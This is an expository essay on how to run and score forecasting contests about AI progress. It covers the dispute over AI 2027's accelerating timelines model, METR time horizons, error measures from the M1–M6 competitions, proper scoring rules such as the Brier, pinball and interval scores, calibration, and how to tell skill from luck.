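Structural models are meant to forecast better than trend extrapolation because they represent what drives the trend. The best-known dispute about such a model concerns AI 2027, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. Its timelines model gave considerable weight to superexponential growth, in which each doubling of the METR time horizon takes less time than the one before.

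If the first doubling takes D months and each later one takes a tenth less time than the one before, an endless series of doublings takes D + 0.9D + 0.81D + …, which adds up to only 10D. With a first doubling of 3.6 months, the time horizon becomes infinite after three years, whether it starts at 27 hours or 27 minutes. The blogger titotal raised this objection in June 2025, arguing that the assumed shape of the curve largely determined the forecast. Eli Lifland, one of the model's authors, accepted some of titotal's criticisms and revised the model, but kept the accelerating trend. The argument for keeping it is that an AI system as capable as people at tasks of every length would have no finite time horizon, so growth must at some point outpace any exponential. That is a reasonable argument about the eventual shape of the curve, but it doesn't establish when the acceleration starts or how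 strong it is, and the forecast dates depend on both.

Early results went against the AI 2027 scenario. In *tdko's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, tdo (2025) posted METR's estimate that GPT-5 could do 25-minute tasks with 80% success. A commenter pointed out that AI 2027's superexponential line reached four hours by the end of 2025, which would have required a doubling about every 45 days from GPT-5's level. Another commenter noted that the best SWE-bench score was about 75% and had to reach 85% by the end of the month to match the scenario.

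By November 2026, readers disagreed about whether the same scenario was too slow or far too fast. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses METR's assessment of Anthropic. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, where AI systems build better AI systems.) METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, which Mowshowitz puts several months ahead of AI 2027. METR's interval ran from about 1.3 to 3 times, so the speed-up could be modest or dramatic.

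Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the AI 2027 scenario with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, the tasks that AI 2027 projected were 111 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 114 times as long as those in Google's. Naam also compared the data with METR time horizons estimated from general benchmark scores, without any structural model, and these were too long by factors of 33 and 41. The scenario's error was therefore only about three times as large as the simpler estimate's. Most of the gap between the scenario and the data probably reflects the difference between tidy test tasks and messy real work, which would also mislead a plain trend. Without the simpler estimate, a reader might blame the whole gap on the scenario.

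With so many outcomes to choose from, supporters and critics can each find a test that suits them. Whoever builds a structural model should therefore list in advance the outcomes they want it judged by, and the organiser should apply the constant-growth baseline to the same outcomes from the same forecast origin. The list should include quantities for which the two forecasts soon differ by more than the measurement error. The METR time horizon a year ahead is a poor choice because mild acceleration and steady doubling give similar forecasts. How much AI speeds up AI research is a better choice because the model assumes it changes first.

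The makers should also run the model without its main mechanism, the feedback from AI research. If it forecasts just as well, its accuracy gives no reason to keep the feedback, however plausible it is. The AI Futures Project has since replaced the disputed model with the AI Futures Model, and METR reported in February 2026 that one of its researchers had published a simplified version. The simplified version should beat a forecast of constant growth, and the full model should beat the simplified version, on outcomes that arrived after the makers had fixed each model's inputs. Sarma and colleagues want institutions independent of AI developers to make such comparisons routinely. A model that fails may still be useful for thinking through scenarios, but its dates deserve no more trust than those from a trend line.

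### Fixing the baselines before entries open

Makridakis and colleagues warn competition organisers about "HARKing", or hypothesising after the results are known, which psychologists try to prevent by registering their studies in advance. Choosing a baseline after seeing the outcomes causes the same trouble. The rule should be that, before entries open, the organiser publishes every baseline's formula, data, settings and code, and changes none of them afterwards. For a contest on AI progress this means the following:

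1. Publish the actual forecasts as well as the formulas, except for the median of entrants. An entrant who copies a baseline will only tie with it.
2. Calculate constant growth twice, once from the whole record and once from a short recent window, such as the last 24 months. Name one of them as the official baseline and report results against both. Older technologies favour the long window and METR's recent results favour the short one, so leaving either out would hide a real disagreement.
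3. State the value of φ for the slowing trend and the ceiling for each capped score.
4. Say how the baselines will change if a measure changes version. Whatever conversion the organiser applies to the question's threshold or outcome should apply to the baselines too.
5. For the median, count each team once and leave out the entrant under comparison. In a field of five, an entrant's own forecast can easily be the median.
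6. Compare average errors over all the questions. On a single question, one of several baselines may come very close by chance, as the four-month doubling did.
7. Label any baseline that someone adds later as an afterthought, and keep it out of the official results. It can become an official baseline in the next contest.

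## Measuring the error of numerical forecasts

The organisers of M1 found that the ranking of methods depended on the error measure. *The Accuracy of Extrapolation (Time Series) Methods* (Makridakis, Andersen and colleagues, 1982) reported five measures: the mean percentage error, the median percentage error, the mean squared error, the average rank, and how often one method beat another. On mean squared error, the automatic method AEP was among the best on all 1,001 series but among the worst on the sample of 111 that every method forecast. The other four measures gave more consistent results.

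Mean squared error is erratic because series with large numbers dominate it. One statistician cited M1's ranking on squared error as evidence that a Bayesian method was the most accurate in the contest. Chatfield later showed that five series had largely decided that ranking, as Armstrong and Collopy recount in *Error Measures For Generalizing About Forecasting Methods* (1992). A contest on AI would have the same problem if it averaged squared errors for revenue, in dollars, with those for METR time horizons, in hours.

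Armstrong and Collopy tested how much rankings change from one sample to another by using different error measures to rank 11 methods on each of five groups of 18 yearly series from M1. Counting how often a method beat a no-change forecast gave the most stable rankings, though it ignores the size of the errors. They calculated that mean percentage error would need 49 series, and root-mean-square error 170, to be as reliable as that count was with 18. The measures also produced different rankings, with an average correlation between them of 0.34 on 18 series and 0.68 on 90, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

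A later and larger study, *On the selection of forecasting accuracy measures* (2022), found only small discrepancies between measures. This is compatible with the earlier result, because measures disagree less as the number of series grows. But a contest on AI will have few series, so its organiser has to choose the measure carefully.

### Two forecasts of the same outcome

Suppose a series runs 2, 4, 8, 16 and the next value is 32. One entrant forecast 20 and another forecast 44. In the table, y is the outcome, f is the forecast and e is the size of the miss. A step is the size of the change from one past value to the next, so the steps here are 2, 4 and 8. The last column shows a no-change forecast of 16 for comparison.

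| Measure | Formula | Forecast of 20 | Forecast of 44 | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute error | e | 12 | 12 | 16 |
| Absolute percentage error | 100 × e / y | 37.5% | 37.5% | 50% |
| sMAPE | 200 × e / (y + f) | 46% | 32% | 67% |
| MASE | e / average step | 2.6 | 2.6 | 3.4 |
| RMSSE | √(e² / average squared step) | 2.3 | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| Overall weighted average | Half of (sMAPE / sMAPE of no change) + half of (MASE / MASE of no change) | 0.72 | 0.61 | 1 |
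| Error in doublings | log₂(f / y), ignoring the sign | 0.68 | 0.46 | 1 |

When there are several outcomes, the organiser averages the errors over all of them or, for RMSSE, averages the squared errors and then takes the root.

Percentage error became popular because it doesn't depend on a series' units or size. But it is undefined when the outcome is zero and can be huge when the outcome is close to zero. M1's organisers had to leave out a few series with errors above 1,000%. Percentage error also favours low forecasts, because a forecast of a positive quantity can't be more than 100% too low but can be too high by any percentage. In his R-bloggers post *Errors on percentage errors*, Hyndman traces this criticism to Armstrong in 1985. Yet *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) reports that papers at leading machine-learning conferences still use percentage error on data for which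 it is clearly unsuitable.

The symmetric mean absolute percentage error, or sMAPE, was meant to correct the bias by dividing the error by the average of the outcome and the forecast. *Evaluating Accuracy (or Error) Measures*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, concluded that no measure was best in every respect but preferred sMAPE and mean squared error for reporting a method's results. M3 and M4 both used sMAPE. Goodwin and Lawton objected in *On the asymmetry of the symmetric mean absolute percentage error* (1999) that it is far from symmetric. In the table, two forecasts that each miss by 12 score 46% and 32%. Kolassa notes in *The Symmetric Mean Absolute Percentage Error* (2026) that when the outcome is zero, sMAPE is 200% whatever the forecast. If no AI system solved a single problem on a new test, entrants who had forecast 1% and 60% would get the same score. Hyndman's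 R-bloggers post also shows that researchers have used several formulas under the name sMAPE and misstated the range of possible values, so organisers should publish the full formula they use.

Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, proposed the mean absolute scaled error, or MASE. They tested it and the usual measures on three ordinary series, including Disney's monthly stock returns, and every measure except MASE gave infinite or undefined values on at least one of them. MASE divides a method's average miss by the average miss of a simple baseline on the past data, which repeats the last value one period ahead. For seasonal data, M4 used the value from the same season a year earlier. A MASE of 2 means that the misses were about twice the usual change from one period to the next. The method may still have beaten the no-change forecast, because longer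 horizons and faster growth make that forecast worse too. In the example, the no-change forecast has a MASE of 3.4, and both entrants beat it.

M5 used a version of MASE called the root mean squared scaled error, or RMSSE, which uses squared errors instead of absolute errors. Squaring makes it more sensitive to a few large misses. M5's organisers calculated the average squared step only from each product's first sale onwards, since the zeros before a product's launch would have made the average too small.

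M4 ranked single-number forecasts by their overall weighted average, which combines sMAPE and MASE, as MOFC's *M4 competition* explains. The organisers averaged each measure over all 100,000 series and divided it by the result for Naive 2, the seasonally adjusted no-change forecast. This meant they didn't have to choose between the two measures, but the combined score has the faults of both and is hard to interpret. From a score of 0.72, a reader can tell that a method did better than Naive 2, but not how large its errors were.

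### Forecasting the median or the mean

An entrant who is unsure of the outcome has to choose one number, and the best choice depends on how error is measured. Suppose someone sees a 40% chance that the longest METR time horizon at the end of next year will be 100 hours and a 60% chance that it will be 400. Their expected absolute error is smallest if they forecast the median of their beliefs, 400. Expected squared error is smallest at the mean, 280, even though they are sure that this won't be the outcome. Expected percentage error is smallest at 100, the less likely of the two values, because forecasting 400 when the outcome is 100 is a 300% error, while forecasting 100 when the outcome is 400 is a 75% error.

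The best forecast under MASE is the median of the possible outcomes, while the best under squared error is the mean. *Commentary on evaluating hierarchical forecasts* points out that the two differ when the distribution of outcomes is not symmetric. Two entrants with identical beliefs can therefore submit different numbers if they guess differently about which measure will be used. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009) warns that a mismatch between the measure and the task can lead to "grossly misguided inferences", and recommends specifying the measure in advance.

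Makridakis and colleagues wanted accurate forecasts of average sales, so M5 used squared error. Many of its products sold nothing on most days. Take a product that in ten days sells nothing on six, one unit on two and five units on two. Its median daily sales are 0 and its mean is 1.2. Always forecasting 0 gives an average absolute error of 1.2, while always forecasting 1.2 gives 1.52, so the forecast that would leave the shelf empty scores better. With squared error, the forecast of 1.2 scores better, with an average of 3.76 against 5.2 for the forecast of 0.

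### Series that keep doubling

Percentage error can mislead when an AI series grows fast. When METR's time horizon rose from one hour to 27, a forecast of no change had an error of 96%, while a forecast of 54 hours would have had an error of 100%. By this measure, missing all the growth was slightly better than being one doubling too high. Measured in doublings, the error is 4.8 for the forecast of no change and 1 for the forecast of 54 hours.

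MASE has a different problem with such series. Its scale comes from the small early steps, so the result depends on how far back the data go. In the example, starting the series at 8 instead of 2 would reduce both entrants' MASE from 2.6 to 1.5. If the series kept doubling until the outcome was 2,048, a forecast with the same 37.5% error would have a MASE of 6.8. An average over several targets would then give the most weight to the series that had grown the most. R-bloggers' *Are you sure you’re precise?* (2019) makes a similar criticism of dividing by a series' past mean, which also changes as new data arrive.

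Taking logarithms first solves this. In base 2, the series becomes 1, 2, 3, 4. Every step is 1, so the two entrants' MASE equals their errors in doublings, 0.68 and 0.46. If the series doubles every 3.6 months, these errors mean that the forecast of 20 was 2.4 months behind the actual trend and the forecast of 44 was 1.7 months ahead. Taking logarithms doesn't change the order of the possible outcomes, so the best forecast is still the median.

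The asymmetry that Goodwin and Lawton criticised in sMAPE is useful here, because forecasts of half the outcome and of double the outcome both score 67%. But sMAPE can't exceed 200% for positive numbers, so it hardly distinguishes between very bad forecasts. A forecast that is too low by a factor of 27 scores 186%, and one that is too low by a factor of 729 scores 199%.

### Scores with a ceiling

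A rise from 90% to 95% on an AI benchmark halves the failures. Suppose the outcome is 95% and two entrants forecast 90% and 97.5%. In percentage points, the first forecast missed by twice as much as the second. But the first entrant expected twice as many failures as there were and the second expected half as many, so in that sense they were equally wrong. Percentage error also depends on whether the organiser counts successes or failures. The forecast of 90% has an error of about 5% if the target is the success rate and 100% if it is the failure rate.

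Log odds (the logit scale) avoid this, because swapping successes and failures changes only their sign. The two errors are then 0.75 and 0.72. A five-point miss in the middle of the scale, between 50% and 55%, is an error of only 0.20.

Log odds exaggerate small differences near the ceiling. On a test with 500 problems, going from two failures to one changes the log odds by 0.70, almost as much as going from 90% to 95%, which takes 25 more correct answers. A perfect score has infinite log odds. The organiser can prevent this by adjusting any forecast or outcome that is less than two percentage points from zero or the ceiling so that it is exactly two points away, then calculating the error. Armstrong and Collopy handled extreme ratios in much the same way, replacing any below 0.01 with 0.01 and any above 10 with 10.

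### Averaging across targets

M1 to M4 gave every series equal weight. M5 weighted each series by its dollar sales over the last 28 days of the training data, on the grounds that a retailer cares most about the products that bring in the most money. M5 grouped sales at twelve levels of detail, such as product, shop and state. Total sales are the same at every level, so the levels counted equally. Makridakis and colleagues saw no reason to favour one level, because the contest did not serve any particular decision.

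Giving every question equal weight in a contest on AI would also involve a judgment, though a less visible one. Suppose there are ten questions about programming benchmarks and one about employment, and the organiser has put all the errors on a common scale. One entrant has an average error of 0.5 on programming and an error of 1.5 on employment. Another has an average error of 0.7 on programming and an error of 0.5 on employment. If all eleven questions count equally, the first entrant wins with an average error of 0.59 against 0.68, but that result depends on how many programming tests happened to exist. If the two subjects count equally, the second entrant wins with an average of 0.6 against 1.0.

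Questions about AI have no common measure of importance, such as sales in dollars. A labour ministry might give most weight to employment, and a cybersecurity agency to hacking ability. The organiser should ask the intended users how much each question matters to them, publish the weights before entries open, and afterwards release the errors on every question so that others can apply their own weights. Very unequal weights make the result depend more on luck. If one question out of eleven carries half the weight, and the errors are independent and similar in size, the weighted average is about as reliable as a simple average over four questions.

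The targets also need a common scale. One option is to divide an entrant's average error on each type of target by the official baseline's average error on the same questions. The organiser should then combine these ratios with a geometric mean. If an entrant's errors are half the baseline's on one type and double on another, the ordinary average of 0.5 and 2 is 1.25, which makes the entrant look worse than the baseline, while the geometric mean is 1. Egrioglu and Fildes (2020) describe a geometric mean of such ratios as an alternative to MASE. Dividing errors one question at a time would be risky because the baseline's error on a question can be zero. In the example of 2, 4, 8, 16, a constant-growth baseline would have forecast exactly 32, so both entrants' errors would be divided by zero.

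### A measure for each type of target

| Target | Main measure | Why | Best objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR time horizon, AI companies' revenue | Error in doublings | Treats half and double the outcome alike, whatever the starting date of the series | Going from 1 hour to 2 counts as much as going from 500 to 1,000 |
| Scores on AI benchmarks | Error in log odds, limited near zero and the ceiling | Shows how far off the forecast was about the remaining failures | The last failures may come from faulty tasks |
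| Share of firms using AI, relative employment | MASE | Steps stay similar in size, and negative values cause no trouble | After a quiet period, one shock can dominate the average |
| Monthly counts with many zeros, such as serious AI incidents | RMSSE | Forecasting zero every month is not the best strategy | One exceptional month can decide the result |

Counting doublings hides the absolute size of a miss, which is a serious objection for anyone making decisions. Armstrong and Collopy raised it against relative errors in general, pointing out that cutting a miss from 40 to 20 counts the same as cutting it from 10 to 5, although the first may save four times as much money. An investor in data centres needs to know how many billions a revenue forecast was off by. Doublings are still the better main measure for comparing forecasters, because otherwise the largest values would decide the ranking,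 as they did with M1's squared errors. The organiser can publish the misses in dollars and hours next to them. For METR's series, small differences in doublings mean little because the estimates can be wrong by a whole doubling, far more than the difference of 0.22 between the errors of the forecasts of 20 and 44.

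## Scoring probabilities and ranges

A single number is often not enough for a decision. Cotra's January 2026 forecast for the METR time horizon had a median of 24 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. Suppose an agency is building defences against AI systems that can carry out long hacking tasks, and each hour of task length it fails to prepare for costs four times as much as each hour it prepares for needlessly. Its expected cost is lowest if it prepares for the 80th percentile, 40 hours, which leaves a one-in-five chance of having done too little. The agency could not have worked out that figure from the median alone.

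Forecasting competitions were slow to require more than single-number forecasts. M1 and M3 had no measure of uncertainty, although Robert Winkler, who ran the combined forecasts in M1, had published a score for ranges in 1972. According to Makridakis and colleagues, a 2014 energy-forecasting contest required 99 percentiles of each outcome, M4 required two, and M5 required nine. M4's two percentiles were the ends of a 95% range. For each of 100 assets, M6 entrants gave the probabilities that its return would rank in the top fifth, the second fifth, and so on.

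### Ranges that were too narrow

A 95% range should contain the outcome 95% of the time. *Confidence intervals. An empirical investigation of the series in the M-competition* checked this on M1's 1,001 series. The ranges contained about the right share of the data used to fit the methods, but for most series, horizons and methods, far too many later outcomes fell outside them.

M4's two most accurate methods did much better at specifying 95% ranges, a success the organisers called "amazing". In *Forecasting in social settings*, Makridakis and colleagues tested the runner-up on the M1 and M3 data, where its 95% ranges contained 94.5% of outcomes on average. The share for automatic versions of exponential smoothing and ARIMA was as low as 76.8% and never above 95%. At 76.8%, outcomes fell outside the range nearly five times as often as they should have.

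Standard methods produce narrow ranges partly because they assume the chosen model is correct. They also tend to ignore errors in the model's estimated parameters and assume large shocks are as rare as in a normal distribution. M4's runner-up instead combined the ranges of its component methods, weighting them so that the combined ranges would contain the right share of outcomes without being too wide. A trend line for the METR time horizon has all three of the standard methods' problems. Its statistical range reflects uncertainty in estimating a single growth rate, but the larger risk is that the growth rate will change.

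M5 had a separate contest for uncertainty, which required nine percentiles giving the median and the ends of 50%, 67%, 95% and 99% ranges (Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues, 2021, *The M5 uncertainty competition*). The leading entries had the least advantage over simple methods on the most detailed series, sales of one product in one shop. Kolassa built a baseline that took its percentiles from each product's past sales on the same weekday. It was competitive with the top 50 entries on those detailed series, but not on totals for shops or states.

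*Predicting/hypothesizing the findings of the M5 competition* similarly concludes that simple methods applied to one series at a time may still compete on detailed data and in estimating the tails (the extreme ends of the distribution). Forecasts of the tails are hard to test without a lot of data. M5 had 42,840 series and 28 test days, so if the forecasts were accurate, about 6,000 outcomes should have exceeded the highest percentile forecast, the 99.5th. In a contest with 40 questions about AI, the expected number would be 0.2.

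### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe. The Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, has this property. Suppose someone believes that an event has a 70% chance. If they report 70%, they expect a score of

0.7 × (1 − 0.7)² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21

Reporting 90% would give an expected score of 0.25, and so would reporting 50%. In general, someone who believes p and reports r has an expected score of

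p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p(1 − p) + (r − p)²

The first term on the right reflects how uncertain the event is, and the forecaster can't change it. The second term is zero only when the reported probability equals the one the forecaster believes.

Scoring forecasts by the absolute difference between the forecast and the outcome is not proper. With this rule, lower scores are better, and someone who believes an event is 70% likely would expect a score of 0.42 for reporting 70% but 0.30 for reporting 100%, so their best strategy would be to claim certainty.

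The table gives the main proper scores, with y for the outcome. Lower is better in every row.

| Score | What the entrant submits | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Brier | The probability p of an event | (p − o)², where o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not |
| Logarithmic | A probability or a full distribution | −ln(the probability, or probability density, given to what happened) |
| Pinball | A percentile q at level τ (0.8 for the 80th) | τ × (y − q) if y is at least q; otherwise (1 − τ) × (q − y) |
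| Interval | A range with probability 1 − α | Width + (2/α) × the distance by which y falls outside |
| Ranked probability | Probabilities for ordered categories | Sum over the categories of (F − O)², where F is the total probability up to and including that category, and O is 1 if the outcome is in it or a lower one, otherwise 0 |
| Continuous ranked probability | A full distribution | ∫ (F(x) − O(x))² dx, where F(x) is the probability of an outcome of at most x, and O(x) is 1 if y is at most x, otherwise 0 |

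### When a 1% event happens

The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most when something happens that a forecaster thought very unlikely.

| Forecast for an event that happened | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.69 |
| 10% | 0.810 | 2.30 |
| 1% | 0.980 | 4.61 |
| 0.1% | 0.998 | 6.91 |
| 0% | 1 | Infinite |

When an event happens, forecasts of 1% and 0.1% get nearly the same Brier score, although the second treats the event as ten times less likely. The scores differ by 0.018, a fifth of the difference between forecasts of 50% and 60%. Under the logarithmic score, the difference between 1% and 0.1% is 2.30, nearly 13 times the difference between 50% and 60%.

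Disaster planners care a great deal whether a risk is 1% or 0.1%, which is a good argument for the logarithmic score. But a small contest has too few questions to test the difference. If 40 independent events each have a 1% chance of happening, there is a 67% chance that none of them does. If one does happen, that single question may decide the ranking. A sensible compromise is to rank entrants by the Brier score and also publish logarithmic scores, counting forecasts below 1% as 1% and those above 99% as 99%.

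### Scoring numbers

The pinball score for the 80th percentile has the same four-to-one ratio as the agency's costs. Each hour of error adds 0.8 to the score if the outcome is higher than the forecast and 0.2 if it is lower. If we take 27 hours as the outcome for Cotra's forecast, her 20th percentile of 15 hours scores 0.2 × 12 = 2.4, her median of 24 scores 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, and her 80th percentile of 40 scores 0.2 × 13 = 2.6. The pinball score at the median is always half the absolute error.

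For a 90% range, α is 0.1, so the interval score adds 20 points for every unit by which the outcome falls outside the range. Suppose the outcome is 68. The range 40–60 is 20 wide and misses by 8, so it scores 20 + 20 × 8 = 180. The range 30–75 contains the outcome, so it scores only its width, 45. If the outcome had been 55, the narrow range would have had the better (lower) score, 20 against 45. An entrant therefore gains from a narrow range only if outcomes rarely fall outside it.

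The interval score for a 90% range is 20 times the sum of the pinball scores for its two ends. If the range is 40–60 and the outcome is 68, the lower end, a 5th percentile, scores 0.05 × 28 = 1.4, and the upper end, a 95th percentile, scores 0.95 × 8 = 7.6. These add up to 9, so the interval score is 180.

The ranked probability score is for ordered categories, where a near miss should score better than a distant one. Suppose an organiser asks whether the METR time horizon will be under 20 hours, 20 to 40, 40 to 80, or over 80, and the outcome is in the second band. One entrant gave the four bands 10%, 40%, 40% and 10%, and another gave them 10%, 40%, 10% and 40%. Both have the same logarithmic score because both gave 40% to the correct band. The first has a better (lower) ranked probability score, 0.27 compared with 0.42, because the second put more probability far from the outcome.

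In M6, giving each asset a 20% chance of finishing in each fifth of the performance ranking would earn an average ranked probability score of 0.8, or 0.16 after dividing by the five categories. This forecast takes no skill, so it is a natural baseline. *The M6 forecasting competition* (2024) reports that entrants had difficulty forecasting relative performance and that their forecasts had only a limited connection with how they invested. Asking for probabilities doesn't ensure that anyone will use them to make decisions.

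The continuous ranked probability score works in the same way for numbers, without dividing them into bands. The forecaster who saw a 40% chance of 100 hours and a 60% chance of 400 can submit exactly that. The score is 0.4² × 300 = 48 if the outcome is 400, and 0.6² × 300 = 108 if it is 100, so the expected score is 72. Submitting only 400 would give an expected score of 120, because for a single number this score equals the absolute error.

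It is hard for a person to give a full distribution, but a few percentiles come close to one. The continuous ranked probability score is twice the average pinball score over every possible percentile, so twice the average over nine of them approximates it. Epidemiologists have used this format to forecast infectious disease, and *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2021) introduces the scores that suit it.

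For a series that keeps doubling, the organiser should take logarithms of the percentiles and the outcome before scoring them, for the same reasons as with single numbers. Entrants can still submit ordinary percentiles, since the logarithm of the time horizon's 80th percentile is the 80th percentile of its logarithm.

### Hyndman's objection to M4's interval score

M4 combined series measured in different units, so the organisers could not simply average the interval scores. They divided each score by the average past change in the series, as they did for MASE. According to Makridakis and colleagues, Hyndman objected that this scaled score seemed ad hoc and had unknown properties. He wanted forecasters to submit whole distributions and organisers to evaluate them with established scores.

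Dividing the score by past changes keeps it proper, because the divisor is fixed before anyone forecasts. But, as with MASE, the weight of a fast-growing series then depends on when its record starts.

A second problem is that "a 90% range" is ambiguous. It could leave out 5% at each end, or 1% at one end and 9% at the other. Askanazi, Diebold and colleagues (2018), in *On the Comparison of Interval Forecasts*, argue that ranking ranges is difficult, and perhaps impossible, when forecasters have not said which kind they chose. Suppose two people agree that a record-breaking AI model has the same chance of appearing each day, with an average wait of 100 days. The shortest 90% range for the wait is 0 to 230 days, while the range that leaves out 5% at each end is about 5 to 300 days. Both are correct, but their expected interval scores are 430 and 397, where lower is better, so the first forecaster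 does worse only because they interpreted the question differently.

Other ways of scoring ranges have worse faults. Suppose an organiser scores each range by its width in hours, plus a fixed penalty of 10 points for a miss, with lower scores being better. A zero-width range would never score worse than 10, whereas an honest 90% range might be 200 hours wide and so score at least 200. Askanazi and colleagues call this kind of failure the Casella paradox. They conclude that forecasters should give full distributions, which contain more information and can be compared using the logarithmic score.

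Makridakis did not ask for distributions in M4 because, as he told Hyndman in *M4 Forecasting Competition*, doing so would have excluded more than 95% of the methods, which he said could not even produce ranges. He chose to make ranges optional and offer a prize for the best. Hyndman replied that exponential smoothing and neural networks can both produce ranges. Hyndman was right about what was technically possible, but an organiser also has to consider how much work entrants will do.

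M5's format was a good compromise. It specified which percentiles to forecast, which removed the ambiguity about ranges, and its nine percentiles show most of a distribution's shape. An AI contest with human entrants could ask for five, such as the 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th. Two forecasters with the same 90% range may disagree widely about which values inside it are likely, and the middle three percentiles would show much of that disagreement.

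### Calibration and sharpness

Forecasters are calibrated if events to which they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Forecasts are sharper when their probabilities are closer to 0 or 100%, or their ranges are narrower. Calibration alone is not very useful. If 30 of 100 events happen, someone who says 30% every time is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.21, but their forecasts don't show which events are more likely. Suppose another person says 90% for 20 of the events, of which 18 happen, and 15% for the other 80, of which 12 happen. This person is also calibrated, but their forecasts are sharper and have a better Brier score of 0.12.

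Sharpness without calibration is no better, since anyone can state extreme probabilities. Proper scores reward both, so they rank entrants better than a check of calibration alone. MOFC's results for M4 give the interval score alongside the difference between the share of outcomes that should fall inside the ranges and the share that did. This difference measures miscalibration but doesn't show its cause, because ranges that are too narrow and ranges in the wrong place both contain too few outcomes.

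A calibration chart groups forecasts by their stated probability and plots how often the events happened. With a few dozen questions, the groups are too small to measure this reliably. Forty questions split evenly into five groups make eight per group. If someone gives eight independent events a 70% chance each and is exactly right about the odds, there is a 19% chance that half or fewer of them will happen and a 6% chance that all eight will. The chart would make the same forecaster look overconfident in the first case and underconfident in the second. Estimating the frequency to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, would take about 320 questions in that group. Questions about AI often depend on the same few developments, so they would require even more.

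### Judging people by the surprises they foresaw

After a surprise, journalists look for the people who predicted it, which is a bad way to find good forecasters. Suppose a contest has 100 questions about unlikely events, and five of the events happen. One forecaster gives every event a 50% chance, and another gives every event a 5% chance.

| Questions scored | Brier score for always saying 50% | Brier score for always saying 5% |
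|---|---|---|
| The five events that happened | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| All 100 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

The first forecaster looks far better on the five famous questions, but the second, who gave the right probability throughout, is about five times better on the full set. A proper score is no longer proper once someone uses the outcomes to choose which questions to score, because forecasters who know that only the events that happen will count do best by predicting every disaster with certainty.

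In a 2017 paper, the statistician Sebastian Lerch and colleagues called this the forecaster's dilemma. The 2008 recession may be an example. Makridakis and colleagues cite a *Business Week* report from December 2007 that 2 of 34 forecasters expected a recession the following year. The few who foresaw it could not later predict other extreme events equally well. If each of the 34 had predicted a recession at random in one year out of twenty, we would expect 1.7 of them to be right by luck.

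The same caution applies to AI forecasts. Someone who forecast in March 2025 that METR's time horizon would be 27 hours in November 2026 would have seemed extreme, and now looks impressive. But a person who expects every AI measure to rise much faster than its trend will be right about whichever one does. Before trusting this forecaster, we should check what they forecast at the same time for revenue, employment and the AI benchmarks that stalled. Likewise, habitual sceptics will look wise if we judge them only on AI breakthroughs that failed to arrive on time.

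People who care most about extremes can still give them extra weight, as long as they also score the quiet periods. For METR time horizons, an organiser could calculate the continuous ranked probability score only over values above 40 hours. Entrants would then lose points for giving those values a high probability if the outcome was 20 hours, or a low probability if it was 80. The organiser would have to choose the 40-hour threshold before seeing any outcomes.

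### Different questions at different times

People on a forecasting platform choose which questions to answer and when, so their average scores are hard to compare. Someone who answers only questions with obvious answers can have an excellent Brier score, and someone who forecasts the day before a question closes knows more than someone who forecast months earlier.

A relative score compares each forecast with other people's forecasts on the same question at the same time. Suppose a question is open for 100 days and the event happens. The crowd forecasts 40% for the first 90 days, then 95% after some news. An early forecaster says 60% on the first day and never updates, while a late one joins on day 91 and says 97%. The early forecaster's Brier score is 0.16 and the late one's is 0.0009.

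The relative score is the crowd's Brier score minus the forecaster's, averaged over the 100 days, with days without a forecast counted as zero. The early forecaster was better than the crowd by 0.20 for 90 days and worse by about 0.16 for ten, averaging +0.16. The late forecaster gets +0.0002. This is fairer because the early forecaster knew something that others did not, while the late one mostly repeated the news. The early forecaster still lost some credit for failing to update.

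Subtracting the crowd's score keeps the rule proper as long as the forecaster can't influence the crowd. Dividing by it can give misleading results. The skill score, a common measure of this kind, is 1 minus the ratio of the forecaster's score to a reference score. Suppose two events happen, and a forecaster says 80% for both while the reference says 90% for one and 50% for the other. The forecaster's Brier score is 0.04 for both events, and the reference's scores are 0.01 and 0.25. The two skill scores are −3 and 0.84, which average −1.08 even though the forecaster's total Brier score is less than a third of the reference's. Averaging the Brier scores first gives a skill score of 0.69. *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics* (2019) warns that even then the skill-score versions of the Brier and logarithmic scores are biased and lose useful information about how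 far apart two forecasters are.

Relative scores depend on who else takes part. The same forecasts score higher against a careless crowd than against experts, so a score of +0.05 on one platform may represent less skill than +0.02 on another. Forecasters can also score well by reading the news quickly and seeking out questions on which few others have updated their forecasts. This skill is of little use to someone who needs to know about AI two years from now. The organiser of an AI contest can reduce both problems by having everyone answer the same questions on the same dates, and by reporting scores against a fixed baseline as well as against the crowd.

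## Telling skill from luck

Someone comes first in every ranking, even if all the entrants are equally good. In *Who has the best probabilities?*, MacKay (2025) describes winning his university department's contest to predict the matches of the 2010 football World Cup. His average Brier score was 0.002 better than that of the runner-up, who copied bookmakers' odds. By his rule of thumb, the lead would have to be about ten times as large to show who was the better forecaster, so he concludes he probably got lucky.

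### A year of live forecasts in M6

The M6 competition used shares in 50 large American companies and 50 exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of assets. In each of twelve four-week rounds, starting in March 2022, teams submitted the probability that each asset's return would rank in each fifth of the 100. They also submitted a portfolio, which could include bets that prices would fall. The organisers scored forecasts by the ranked probability score and portfolios by return divided by the standard deviation of daily returns, so taking bigger risks did not help by itself. The forecasting baseline treated each fifth as equally likely, and the investment baseline held equal amounts of all 100 assets.

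*The M6 forecasting competition* reports that 163 teams took part from the first round. Over the year, 38 of them beat the forecasting baseline, 47 beat the investment baseline and 11 beat both. If the two abilities were unrelated, we would expect about 11 teams to beat both (38 × 47 / 163). Among the 138 teams whose forecasts differed from the baseline, the correlation between forecasting and investment scores was 0.04.

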